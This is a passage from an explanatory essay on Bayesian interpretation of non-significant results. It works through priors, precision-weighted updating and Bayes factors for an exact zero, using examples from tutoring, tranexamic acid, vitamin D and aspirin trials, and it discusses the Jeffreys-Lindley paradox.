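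Much of the reason for ruling out the large effect came from the prior. The likelihood ratio against a 10% rate is only 4.4, so a reader who began with even odds between 0% and 10% would still give the higher rate a 19% probability. The organiser called the test "more of a failed experiment than a negative result" and told readers not to update much. That is good advice about a 1% rate, but too cautious about the 10% rate that prompted the test, because a ratio of 4.4 is nearly as strong as a null result from a test with 80% power. The short follow-up is a better reason for caution. If only half of those who pledge within a month do so in the first two weeks or so, the rate to test is 5%, and the ratio drops to 2.1. The organiser had hoped for 50 to 100 people, and no pledges from 50 people would have given a ratio of 194 against a 10% rate.

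Real beliefs also cover the rates between these three. For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians often use beta distributions as priors, which work like a record of earlier conversations. A prior worth 99 conversations with 3 pledges has an expected rate of 3.0%. Fourteen more conversations without a pledge make the record 3 in 113, and the expected rate falls to 2.7%. A prior worth only 3.3 conversations, with a tenth of a pledge, starts at the same expected rate, but the same data lower it to 0.6%. How far the reader's belief moves depends on how much information the prior holds compared with the data.

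### Precisions add

For effects measured on a continuous scale, such as the gain from tutoring, the corresponding calculation uses normal distributions. Let the prior for the true effect δ have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let a study give an estimate d with standard error SE. Then

prior ∝ exp(−(δ − μ)² / 2σ²)

likelihood ∝ exp(−(d − δ)² / 2SE²)

Multiplying the two adds the exponents. Expanding the squares and dropping every term without δ leaves

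−½ × [(1/σ² + 1/SE²) × δ² − 2 × (μ/σ² + d/SE²) × δ]

This is the exponent of another normal curve. The number multiplying δ² is its precision, and completing the square gives its mean:

posterior precision = 1/σ² + 1/SE²

posterior mean = (μ/σ² + d/SE²) / (1/σ² + 1/SE²)

So the precision of the prior and the precision of the study add up, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by their precisions. An equivalent formula is often handier:

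posterior mean = μ + [σ² / (σ² + SE²)] × (d − μ)

The reader's belief should move from the prior mean toward the estimate, and the fraction in brackets is the proportion of that distance it should cover. If the prior's standard deviation equals the standard error, the belief should move halfway.

In *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018), an earlier version of the paper on verdicts, Abadie gives the same formulas and points out that a reader can often recover the estimate from partial information. For example, if we read that tutored pupils did better, with 50 pupils per group and a p-value of 0.21, the p-value gives a z-value of 1.25 and the sample size gives a standard error of 0.20. Multiplying the two gives Study B's estimate of 0.25.

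### Three null results, three posteriors

A reader might expect tutoring to raise scores by 0.20 but be quite unsure, with a prior standard deviation of 0.20. That prior is as precise as Studies B and C, and the district still wants a gain of at least 0.20.

| | Before | After Study A | After Study B | After Study C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (standard error) | | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.20) |
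| Expected effect | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Probability of an effect above 0 | 84% | 89% | 94% | 81% |
| Probability of an effect above 0.1 | 69% | 20% | 81% | 57% |
| Probability of an effect above 0.2 | 50% | 0.2% | 57% | 30% |

Study B's result is non-significant, but it raises the reader's confidence in tutoring on every line because its estimate of 0.25 is higher than the 0.20 the reader already expected. Under normal updating, the expected effect always moves towards the estimate, whatever the p-value.

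A null result can therefore raise the expected effect only if the estimate is above the prior mean, which is possible only when 1.96 standard errors exceed the prior mean. In a study of 100 pupils the significance threshold is 0.39, so any estimate between 0.20 and 0.39 raises the expected effect, and this reader should expect about a third of null results to fall in that range. In a study of Study A's size the threshold is 0.10, so every null result lowers the expected effect. Even for the 100-pupil study, null results lower it on average, so a reader told only that the result was "not significant" should lower the expected effect from 0.20 to about 0.15.

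Study A makes the reader more confident that tutoring helps at all, but nearly certain that it does not help enough to be worth paying for. The reader's prior mean was one standard deviation above zero, and Study A's estimate is one standard error above zero. Each weakly favours a positive effect, and together they favour it slightly more, with a posterior mean 1.2 standard deviations above zero. But the posterior is also four times narrower than the prior, so the probability of real harm, say a loss of more than 0.1, falls from 7% to 0.05%, and the probability of a large benefit falls to almost zero.

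### Changing one input at a time

To compare updates, it helps to have one number for how far a distribution has moved. Total variation distance, which measured the effect of verdicts above, serves for full results too. It is half the area between the prior and posterior curves:

distance = ½ × ∫ |p(δ | data) − p(δ)| dδ

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 100 percentage points if the two curves do not overlap. It is 5 points for the outreach test. For the tutoring studies, it is 67 points for Study A, 17 for Study B and 23 for Study C. All three tutoring studies have the same verdict, but Study A, the most precise, moves this reader's beliefs three to four times as far as the others.

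The next table starts from Study C and changes a single input in each row.

| What changes | Expected effect, before and after | Probability above 0.1, before and after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Study C) | 0.20 → 0.125 | 69% → 57% | 23 |
| Prior mean 0 | 0 → 0.025 | 31% → 30% | 17 |
| Prior mean 0.4 | 0.40 → 0.225 | 93% → 81% | 41 |
| Prior standard deviation 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 98% → 97% | 7 |
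| Prior standard deviation 0.8 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 55% → 42% | 60 |
| Standard error 0.05 (Study A) | 0.20 → 0.06 | 69% → 20% | 67 |
| Standard error 0.8 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 69% → 68% | 2 |
| Estimate 0.25 (Study B) | 0.20 → 0.225 | 69% → 81% | 17 |
| Estimate −0.15 | 0.20 → 0.025 | 69% → 30% | 41 |

All nine results are non-significant. The study's precision makes the largest difference, taking the distance from 2 points to 67. The width of the prior matters nearly as much, because the expected effect depends only on the ratio of the standard error to the prior's standard deviation. Either making the prior four times as wide or cutting the standard error to a quarter brings the expected effect to 0.06. But the reader with the wide prior is left with more doubt, and still gives a 42% probability to an effect above 0.1.

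The reader who expected an effect of zero moves 17 points, but their probability of an effect above 0.1 stays almost the same. This reader has become surer of an opinion they already held. Distance measures how much belief has changed but not the direction, so anyone making a decision should also look at the probability of an effect that matters.

### When the result is a surprise

Under a normal prior, for a given precision, the posterior mean moves the same fraction of the way from the prior mean to the estimate, however surprising the estimate is. The posterior is also equally narrow whether the study agrees with the prior or contradicts it. Many people's beliefs don't work like that. Someone may be fairly sure of an effect size but also know that the whole basis for that belief could be wrong.

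A heavy-tailed prior describes such a person's beliefs. It gives effect sizes far from its centre more probability than a normal curve with the same standard deviation would. A simple one mixes two normal curves with the same centre, with 80% of the weight on a curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 20% on a curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The overall standard deviation is still 0.2. The reader updates each curve with the formulas above, then shifts weight towards whichever curve made the observed estimate more probable.

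If this prior is centred on 0.20, Study C's result is not very surprising. The wide curve's weight drops from 20% to 13%, and the expected effect falls to 0.16, compared with 0.125 under the normal prior. If earlier reports had instead led the reader to expect a gain of 0.80, Study C's estimate of 0.05 would be very unlikely under the narrow curve, so the wide curve's weight would rise to 89%. The expected effect would fall to 0.25, and the probability of a gain above 0.20 would drop from 99% to 55%. Under a normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation, the expected effect would be 0.425 and the probability of a gain above 0.20 would still be 94%. That 0.425 is an odd result, because it is almost two standard deviations from both the reader's prior expectation and the study's estimate.

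With a heavy-tailed prior, beliefs therefore move less after an unsurprising null result, and more after a surprising one, than they would with a lighter-tailed prior. A heavy-tailed prior suits a reader whose expectations come from a few small or doubtful studies. A reader with many earlier trials of similar treatments can use them to estimate the prior's shape, including its tails. The calculation is different for a prior with a spike at exactly zero.

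### One null result under several priors

Tranexamic acid slows the breakdown of blood clots, and doctors give it to injured patients to reduce bleeding. In the STAAMP trial, crews in air and ground ambulances gave the drug or a placebo to 903 injured Americans whose low blood pressure or fast heartbeat suggested serious blood loss. Thirty days later, 36 of 447 patients on the drug had died (8.1%), compared with 45 of 456 on placebo (9.9%). The difference was not statistically significant.

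Gruen, Matuk and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Statistics to Reanalyze Data From the STAAMP Trial*, reanalysed the trial's data with several priors. The effect size is the risk ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo, so a value below 1 means a lower death rate on the drug. Most of the priors came from CRASH-2, a trial of more than 20,000 patients with a risk ratio of 0.91 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.97). They used that result at its original precision, then widened it twice to represent doubt about whether it applied to ambulance patients. Another prior came from PATCH-Trauma, a smaller trial with a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99). The last was flat, so wide that it favours no effect size over another. In the table, the "before" column is a normal approximation from the stated priors, and the other columns are the paper's results.

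| Prior | Probability of any benefit, before | Probability of any benefit, after | Risk ratio, after (95% interval) | Probability of a ratio below 0.9, after | Probability of a ratio below 0.8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASH-2 | over 99% | 99% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 39% | 0% |
| CRASH-2, widened | 97% | 98% | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) | 46% | 1% |
| CRASH-2, widened further | 83% | 89% | 0.90 (0.75–1.07) | 55% | 12% |
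| PATCH-Trauma | 98% | 99% | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 90% | 53% |
| Flat | 50% | 84% | 0.82 (0.52–1.23) | 69% | 48% |

Gruen and colleagues summarise this as an 84% to 99% probability that the drug reduces deaths. Readers could easily mistake this range for the strength of STAAMP's evidence. When the full CRASH-2 result is the prior, the posterior matches it to two decimal places. With only 81 deaths, STAAMP has about one fortieth of CRASH-2's precision. It therefore moves a reader who accepts CRASH-2 by about 3 points, leaving them nearly certain of a benefit, as they were before.

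The article also reports Bayes factors, including one above 150 for a benefit under the CRASH-2 prior, which it labels "decisive". These figures are the odds after the trial, so they include the prior's contribution. Under the prior widened further, for example, the probabilities after the trial are 89% and 11%, which gives the reported 8.2. Dividing this by the prior odds of about 4.8 gives a factor of 1.7 for the trial itself. The factor is also below 2 under the other priors based on earlier trials.

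The flat prior isolates what the trial adds. Under it, the probability that the effect lies on the same side of zero as the estimate is one minus half the p-value. The article gives the p-value as 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 in different places, which would imply a probability of about 91%. The raw death counts give a p-value of about 0.34 and therefore a probability of 83%, close to the 84% reported for the flat prior.

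None of the priors was centred on no effect. Even the one that Gruen and colleagues call most skeptical was centred on a 9% reduction in deaths. By the same normal formula, a reader whose prior was equally wide but centred on a ratio of 1 would end with about a 66% probability of benefit. The researchers also chose the priors after the trial was over, and describe their analysis as hypothesis-generating. Still, every row of the table contradicts the conclusion that the drug "does not work" in ambulances. The trial weakly favoured benefit, and a reader's remaining confidence should rest mainly on CRASH-2 and on how similar its patients were.

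### How null results add up

The posterior after one study becomes the prior for the next. Because the precisions add, the order of the studies does not matter, and a reader can pool them first and update once. Suppose researchers ran four independent studies with the same estimate and standard error as Study A, four matching Study B, and four matching Study C. Every study would be non-significant.

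| | Four like Study A | Four like Study B | Four like Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate (standard error) | 0.05 (0.025) | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.10) |
| Pooled p-value | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.62 |
| Expected effect, from a prior mean of 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Probability of an effect above 0 | 98% | 99.6% | 81% |
| Probability of an effect above 0.2 | under 0.1% | 67% | 9% |

Four non-significant results can pool into a significant one, as in the first two columns. For studies like B, the pooled result supports tutoring. For studies like A, the pooled result is significant, but the effect is almost certainly too small to matter to the district, because the pooled interval ends at 0.10. For studies like C, the hoped-for gain becomes less likely with each study, and the probability of an effect above 0.2 falls from 30% after one to 9% after four.

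Even people who know some statistics disagree about such cases. *Rationality Quotes May 2013* (2013), a LessWrong thread, contains a long argument that began with a non-significant result in a study of health insurance. One commenter held that if several thousand people are too few to reveal an effect reliably, the effect is too small to matter. The commenter also stressed that "consistent with zero" means exactly that, and asked whether anyone would suspect a coin of bias after six heads in ten throws.

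Six heads in ten throws favour a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair one by 1.2 to 1, and favour a fair coin over one that lands heads 40% of the time by 1.8 to 1. Someone who thought those two biases equally likely should end up slightly more confident that the coin is fair, while someone who suspected only a bias towards heads should grow slightly more suspicious. The commenter was right that the update should be tiny, but its direction depends on the prior. As another participant observed, an update always moves readers towards what they have just seen, so those who expected more should revise downwards.

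The rule about sample size is weaker. One reply cited a pooled analysis of eight trials of daily aspirin, each with thousands of participants. Seven of the trials, including the four largest, showed no significant effect on cancer deaths, but the pooled data showed a reduction of about a fifth. Cancer deaths are rare enough that a trial of a few thousand people may record only a few dozen, so a null result from such a trial does not rule out effects large enough to matter.

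A second reply used trials of vitamin D in older people. Most had estimates of about 5% fewer deaths, but almost none were significant. A reader who took each one as evidence against a benefit would grow more doubtful with every trial, then have to reverse abruptly on seeing a pooled analysis of the same trials, from which one forum member had put the probability of some benefit at 92%. The commenter linked to Slate Star Codex's *Beware Mass-Produced Medical Recommendations* (2014), which criticises searching for studies in which a supplement worked and counting them. That overstates a treatment's effect, while counting non-significant results can understate it.

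### Vitamin D, trial by trial

Four of the vitamin D trials serve as an example. The blogger Dynomight chose them in *The Worthlessness of Vitamin D is Mildly Exaggerated* because their participants began with fairly low levels of the vitamin, and Entropic Thoughts' *Do-it-yourself meta-analysis* pooled them, weighting each by its precision. The ratios in the table compare death rates with and without the supplement. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio for a 5% reduction in deaths over no reduction, first for a reader told only that the result was "not significant" and then for one who knows the estimate and standard error. Values above 1 favour the reduction.

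| Trial | Ratio (95% interval) | Standard error | Verdict alone | Estimate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi, 2003 | 0.90 (0.77–1.07) | 0.077 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Women's Health Initiative, 2006 | 0.92 (0.83–1.01) | 0.046 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| Lyons, 2007 | 0.99 (0.93–1.05) | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| RECORD, 2012 | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) | 0.043 | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| All four | 0.95 (0.91–1.00) | 0.021 | 0.45 | 10.7 |

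The evidence is 2.2 to 1 against a 5% reduction if you know only that four results were not significant, but 10.7 to 1 in favour of it once you know their estimates.

The method of pooling matters too. Entropic Thoughts first counted directions. All four ratios are below 1, and the probability of four results on the same side by chance is 12.5%. A method that combines the four p-values gave 12%. Weighting the estimates by their precision, which uses the most information, gave a p-value of 3%. (The post prints the pooled interval as 0.83 to 0.99, but its standard error implies the one in the table.)

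The likelihood ratio of 10.7 overstates the evidence for vitamin D, because Dynomight chose these four from a longer list after seeing the results. Dynomight warns that anyone who searches long enough can find a pattern to confirm a theory. Two of the largest trials, both published after the forum argument, were less favorable. VITAL (2018) gave 26,000 older Americans a daily supplement or a placebo and found a mortality ratio of 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12). D-Health (2022) gave 21,000 older Australians a large monthly dose or a placebo and found a mortality ratio of 1.04 (0.93 to 1.18). Adding both to the table lowers the likelihood ratio to about 4 and moves the pooled mortality ratio to 0.96. The pooled p-value rises to 0.07, so the result is non-significant again. Someone following the significance verdicts would have gone from "no effect" to "effect" and back, while the probability of a small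 benefit rose and then partly fell.

The results of larger pooled analyses also conflict. *Vitamin D Supplementation and Its Impact on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes* covers 80 trials with about 163,000 participants and gives an odds ratio for death of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99). A 2026 review, *Vitamin D in Cardiovascular Medicine*, cites a pooled analysis of 21 trials with more than 83,000 people that showed no reduction in deaths. *Consensus Statement on Vitamin D Status Assessment and Supplementation* reports that a benefit of 6% to 11% in older pooled analyses disappeared with the newest very large trials, possibly because those trials recruited younger people.

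Dynomight simulated what such trials would show if vitamin D had a modest benefit, concentrated in the fifth of people with low levels. Among simulated trials of 26,000 people lasting five years, 9% showed a significant benefit, 63% a non-significant benefit, 27% a non-significant harm and 1% a significant harm. A trial would need about 570,000 people to have 80% power. On these assumptions, we should expect a run of null results that lean slightly towards benefit. Such a run would also be common if vitamin D did nothing, though each result would then be equally likely to lean towards benefit or harm. The actual trials do rule out the reduction of nearly a third in deaths suggested by comparisons of people with high and low vitamin D levels.

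### Aspirin after 2013

The aspirin example has held up less well. *Antiplatelet Agents for Cancer Prevention* reports a pooled odds ratio for cancer death of 0.79 (0.68 to 0.92) across the eight trials, which had 25,570 patients, with the benefit appearing only after five years or more. ASPREE later tested low-dose aspirin in 19,114 healthy older people in Australia and the United States. After a median of 4.7 years, cancer deaths were higher with aspirin, with a ratio of 1.31 (1.10 to 1.56), according to *Aspirin for Primary Stroke Prevention*. A longer follow-up, *Cancer Incidence and Mortality With Aspirin in Older Adults* (2026), puts the ratio at 1.15 (1.03 to 1.29) after a median of 8.6 years. In *Long-term aspirin use for primary cancer prevention*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2020) pooled 29 trials with 200,679 participants and got 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07).

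Wu and colleagues also looked separately at the trials with more than ten years of follow-up, and the ratio for cancer death was again 1.00, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.14. These longer trials matter because defenders of aspirin argue that it acts slowly, and *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* advises caution about any aspirin trial with less than ten years of follow-up.

Treating the eight early trials as a normal prior and the long ASPREE follow-up as the new study gives a combined ratio of 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10), almost exactly no effect. But the two results are nearly four standard errors apart, far more than chance would usually produce if both measured the same quantity. The average falls where neither source gives much support, as it did for the reader who expected a gain of 0.80 from tutoring. The early trials may have overstated the benefit, or aspirin may affect cancer differently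 in their mostly middle-aged participants than in ASPREE's, whose average age was 75. If the effect does differ, a reader would do better to hold separate beliefs about each group than to average them.

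## When does a null result support an effect of exactly zero?

The normal priors used so far spread a reader's probability smoothly over effect sizes, so any single value, including exactly zero, has zero probability, and no amount of data can change that. A reader with such a prior can become nearly certain that tutoring moves test scores by less than 0.01 standard deviations, but never that it has no effect at all. A null result can support an effect of exactly zero only if the reader gave that value some probability before the study.

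### A prior with a lump at zero

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, built a theory of testing on this idea in the 1930s. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces it to three articles that Jeffreys wrote with Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923, which gave a general scientific law a share of the prior probability. A law often says that some quantity has an exact value. A reader who spreads probability smoothly over all the possible values gives that exact value a probability of zero, and so has rejected the law before seeing any data.

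Jeffreys also had a practical reason. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, quote his 1934 letter to Fisher about fitting curves to the travel times of earthquake waves. Seismologists usually kept the last term of an equation if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error. Jeffreys wanted "a rule with some sort of argument behind it".

The resulting rule compares the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero with an alternative in which it could be any other size, some more probable than others. In the examples here, the sizes under the alternative follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, so τ is roughly the size of effect to expect if there is one. The reader also gives each hypothesis a prior probability, here 50%.

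### The Bayes factor for zero

If the effect is exactly zero, estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of SE. Under the alternative they vary for two reasons, because the true effect could be any of many sizes and because chance adds its own error. The two variances add, so the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(SE² + τ²). The Bayes factor for zero is the height of the first curve at the observed estimate d, divided by the height of the second:

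BF = [(1/SE) × exp(−d² / 2SE²)] / [(1/√(SE² + τ²)) × exp(−d² / 2(SE² + τ²))]

With z for d/SE and r for τ/SE, this simplifies to

BF = √(1 + r²) × exp(−(z²/2) × r²/(1 + r²))

A factor above 1 favours zero. The square root depends only on the alternative and the precision of the study, so a researcher could calculate it before collecting data. The exponential term also depends on the result and shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero.

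For Study A, with τ at 0.2, r is 4. The square root is 4.12, the exponential term is 0.62, and their product is 2.6.

| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-value | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayes factor for zero, τ = 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| Probability of exactly zero, starting from 50% | 72% | 49% | 58% |
| Bayes factor for zero, τ = 1.0 | 12 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Probability of exactly zero, starting from 50% | 92% | 71% | 83% |

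Study A favoured zero by 55 to 1 when the only other possibility was a gain of exactly 0.20. With τ at 0.2 the ratio is only 2.6, because the alternative now includes gains such as 0.03 or 0.08, which fit the estimate of 0.05 at least as well as zero does. The data are strong evidence against a gain of 0.20, but they give little evidence about whether the gain is tiny or zero.

A study's size also limits how strongly it can support zero. The factor is largest when the estimate is exactly zero, when it equals √(1 + r²). With τ at 0.2, this maximum is 1.4 for a study of 100 pupils and 4.1 for one of 1,600. So even if the tutored and untutored pupils in a 100-pupil study had identical average scores, the result would barely favour zero. A study needs about 9,900 pupils for an estimate of exactly zero to favour "no effect" by 10 to 1. For large studies, the maximum grows with the square root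 of the sample size, so researchers must quadruple the sample to double it.

### Vaguer alternatives favour zero

The two halves of the table differ only in the alternative, and the wider one raises the factor for zero in all three studies. This happens because an alternative that covers a wide range gives little probability to values near any one estimate. Study B's estimate of 0.25 would be unremarkable if effects were typically about 0.2, but if they were typically about 1.0, it would be surprisingly small and zero would explain it better.

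The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that the factor grows without limit as τ increases. When r is large, the factor is close to r × exp(−z²/2), which grows in proportion to τ. At a τ of 100, the factor for Study B is 229 to 1 in favour of zero. Even a significant estimate with a z-value of 2.5 (p = 0.012) favours zero once τ exceeds about 23 standard errors. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, quotes Bartlett's remark that an infinitely wide alternative produces "the silly answer" that zero is certain, and warns that an analyst could "prove" any null hypothesis this way.

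So a flat prior, which was useful for isolating what the STAAMP trial added, is useless here. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that this dependence on the prior can surprise people who are used to estimating effects, where the prior matters less as data accumulate. In Study A, raising τ from 0.2 to 1.0 only moves the expected effect under the alternative from 0.047 to 0.050, but it multiplies the factor for zero by almost five, and adding more pupils would not reduce that dependence. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, presents the paradox as a warning about infinitely wide priors in tests.

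Narrowing the alternative can do much less to favour an effect. For any z-value between −1 and 1, the formula favours zero whatever the width, although only very slightly when τ is small. Study B's z-value is just outside that range, and even the width most favourable to an effect, a τ of 0.15, favours one by only 1.06 to 1.

### Larger samples favour zero at the same z-value

A related finding is called Lindley's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a probability as high as 95% given that same result. The next table holds τ at 0.2 and increases the number of pupils, first for a null result with a z-value of 1.00 and then for one on the edge of significance.

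| Pupils in total | Standard error | Factor for zero if z = 1.00 | Estimate if z = 1.96 | Factor for zero if z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 25,600 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 409,600 | 0.0031 | 39 | 0.0061 | 9.4 |

In the last row, a result with a p-value of 0.05 favours zero by more than 9 to 1, because the estimate fits the alternative even worse than it fits zero. The estimate is two standard errors from zero, which is unusual if tutoring does nothing. But it is also only 0.006, and if tutoring has the kind of effect the alternative describes, there was only a 2.4% chance that the effect would be that close to zero.

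The conflict comes from the square root of the sample size, which appears in the Bayes factor but not in the p-value. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys derived this term in 1935, in a test comparing two proportions, and argued from then on that no sensible threshold could be a fixed number of standard errors. He explained that anyone who tests a small departure in a large body of data is "selecting a value out of a long range" and should allow for the selection.

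Lovric complains that statisticians, some of them eminent, confuse Lindley's paradox, which is about more data, with Bartlett's point about vaguer priors. Lindley's original formula did not contain the width of the prior under the alternative hypothesis, which Lindley had left out by mistake and Bartlett added.

Jeffreys expected actual conflicts to be "very rare", while Lovric calls them an "everyday occurrence". Lovric calculates that if the reader starts from 50% and the alternative is as wide as the spread of single measurements, a result with a p-value of 0.05 leaves zero with a probability of 95% once there are about 16,800 observations. Many modern datasets are larger than that, but most clinical trials are smaller. *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) applied a one-line Bayes factor to 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov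 and found 487 instances of the paradox. That is under 1%, which is closer to Jeffreys's expectation than to Lovric's.

José Bernardo, a Bayesian statistician whom Cousins quotes, objects to the whole procedure because, if the true effect is tiny but real, some sample size will make the test favour zero, and the researcher cannot know when this has happened. The mistake is harmless in the tutoring example, since a gain of 0.006 is about a thirtieth of what the district requires. It could matter a great deal in particle physics, where a tiny but precisely measured departure from theory can be the first sign of a new force.

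### Who should choose the alternative?

Because the width of the alternative matters this much, Bayesians have argued for decades about how to set it. Jeffreys looked for general-purpose priors that did not reflect strong advance knowledge. Jeff Rouder, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and others adapted these for psychologists and put them into easy-to-use software. The usual default for comparing two groups is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, that puts half its probability on effects between −0.71 and 0.71 standard deviations. A shared default makes results comparable and stops researchers from adjusting the alternative to get the answer they want. Rouder, Morey and colleagues defend the need for some such choice by arguing that nobody can validly test a null hypothesis without specifying what else might be true.

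The best-known complaint is the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (2015), which simulated studies that all had 50% power. Under the common convention that a Bayes factor of 3 counts as support, the default test wrongly supported zero about 5% of the time when the true effect was 0.64, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. Simonsohn also reanalysed a Facebook experiment in which users who saw pictures of friends who had voted became 0.39% more likely to vote. The p-value was 0.02, but the default Bayes factor favoured zero by 35 to 1. By the formula above, a factor that large requires an alternative about 500 times as wide as the standard error, so the test was in effect comparing no effect on voting with an enormous one.

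Morey, one of the software's developers, gave three replies in the blog post *All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)* (2015). First, the default is a family of priors with an adjustable width, so anyone looking for small effects should choose a narrower one. Second, the test misleads only someone who knows that the effect is small but uses a prior that doesn't reflect this. Third, any reasonable measure of evidence must at first treat small estimates as support for zero. With no data there is no evidence, and an estimate of exactly zero should support zero more strongly as the sample grows. An estimate very close to zero must therefore behave almost the same way until the study is precise enough to distinguish the two.

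The formula behaves as Morey describes. With τ at 0.2, an estimate of 0.05 favours zero by 1.4 to 1 with 100 pupils and by 2.6 to 1 with 1,600. With 6,400 pupils the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1, and with 25,600 the same estimate favours a nonzero effect by 180 to 1. This answers part of the complaint but does not fully cover Simonsohn's simulations. In those, the sample grew as the effect shrank, which kept power at 50%, and the error rate rose with the sample size.

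The first of the three replies is the weakest, because researchers rarely adjust the default. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, looked at the ten latest empirical articles in *Psychological Science* that mentioned Bayes factors, and all ten used a default alternative. In one, 16 people pointed at tilted objects, and the article reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 as support for the direction of tilt having no effect. The confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67, and the data were 1.3 times as likely under an effect of 0.2 as under zero. With a τ of 0.2, the Bayes factor drops from 4.2 to about 1.2. Another article tested whether children would return a favour by giving a sticker to whichever of four characters had earlier given them one. They did so 28% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance, and the interval excluded anything above 32%. The default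 Bayes factor was 5.3, close to the 4.2 in the tilt study, although only the sticker study ruled out a large effect.

In his response to the 2015 post, Wagenmakers invited critics to develop their own versions of Bayesian testing. Some Bayesians had already been doing so. Simonsohn especially recommends the psychologist Zoltan Dienes, who argues for basing the alternative hypothesis on the theory being tested. If a theory predicts that tutoring helps, the alternative should exclude negative effects. If earlier studies suggest a typical gain, that gain should set the scale of the alternative. If no effect could plausibly exceed some maximum, the alternative should exclude anything larger.

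The next table gives the factor for zero under two alternatives of this kind and the two used earlier. The alternative in the third row is the positive half of a normal curve with a τ of 0.2. The alternative in the last row is a normal curve centred on the hoped-for gain of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Alternative | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in either direction, typically 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
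| Effects in either direction, typically 1.0 | 12 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gains only, typically 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Gains of about 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 1.4 |

Study B favours zero under the vague alternative but favours tutoring by almost 2 to 1 under the alternatives that match the theory. Studies A and C favour zero in every row. Study A's factor ranges from 1.5 to 12, while Study C favours zero only slightly except under the vague alternative.

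The early aspirin trials found a reduction in cancer deaths of about a fifth, which can also set the scale for the alternative. If effects under the alternative are typically that large, the later pool of 29 trials favours no effect by about 6.7 to 1.

Critics of this approach say that it lets researchers pick whichever alternative suits them, and that many theories do not predict an effect size. The first problem shrinks if researchers choose the alternative before seeing the data and also report the Bayes factor under several others. The second is less serious because anyone who calculates power has to name an effect size anyway, and data can hardly support a theory that is compatible with any effect. Default alternatives seem defensible when nothing is known about the likely size of an effect, but in most fields with a few completed studies, researchers know something about it.

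Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, told Simonsohn that the 2015 post was entirely right and that a person can do Bayesian statistics for a lifetime without ever calculating a Bayes factor.

### Can an effect be exactly zero?

Gelman also questions the null hypothesis itself. In a 1995 comment quoted by Cousins, he and Donald Rubin wrote that realistic priors in social science do not put a lump of probability on zero. Almost any policy has some effect, however small, and Abadie makes the same argument about economic policies. Edwards and colleagues put it more strongly in 1963, writing that in typical applications everyone concerned knows from the outset that the null hypothesis is false. Kadane reported in 1987 that in about 15 years of looking for a null hypothesis worth believing, he had found only one, in a test of an astrologer.

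Cousins disagrees with these statisticians, noting that particle physicists often believe a null hypothesis to a precision far beyond anything they can measure. For example, the mass of the photon is exactly zero according to current theory. When some physicists proposed a "fifth force" of nature, the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson recommended assigning a probability such as one half to a strength of zero and spreading the rest over the other possible strengths. The same reasoning covers treatments and powers with no believable mechanism, such as astrology or telepathy, because a cause that does not exist has an effect of exactly zero.

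Adrian Raftery replied to Gelman and Rubin that social scientists do behave as if an effect of exactly zero had its own probability, since they often take seriously the idea that an effect is small. But an effect can be small without being zero. George Casella and Roger Berger objected to giving zero the customary 50% probability, on the grounds that nobody runs experiments they expect to fail half the time. They now look too optimistic about how often experiments fail. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Failing to support a hypothesis doesn't show that the effect is zero, so these figures don't establish that the probability of zero should be 50%.

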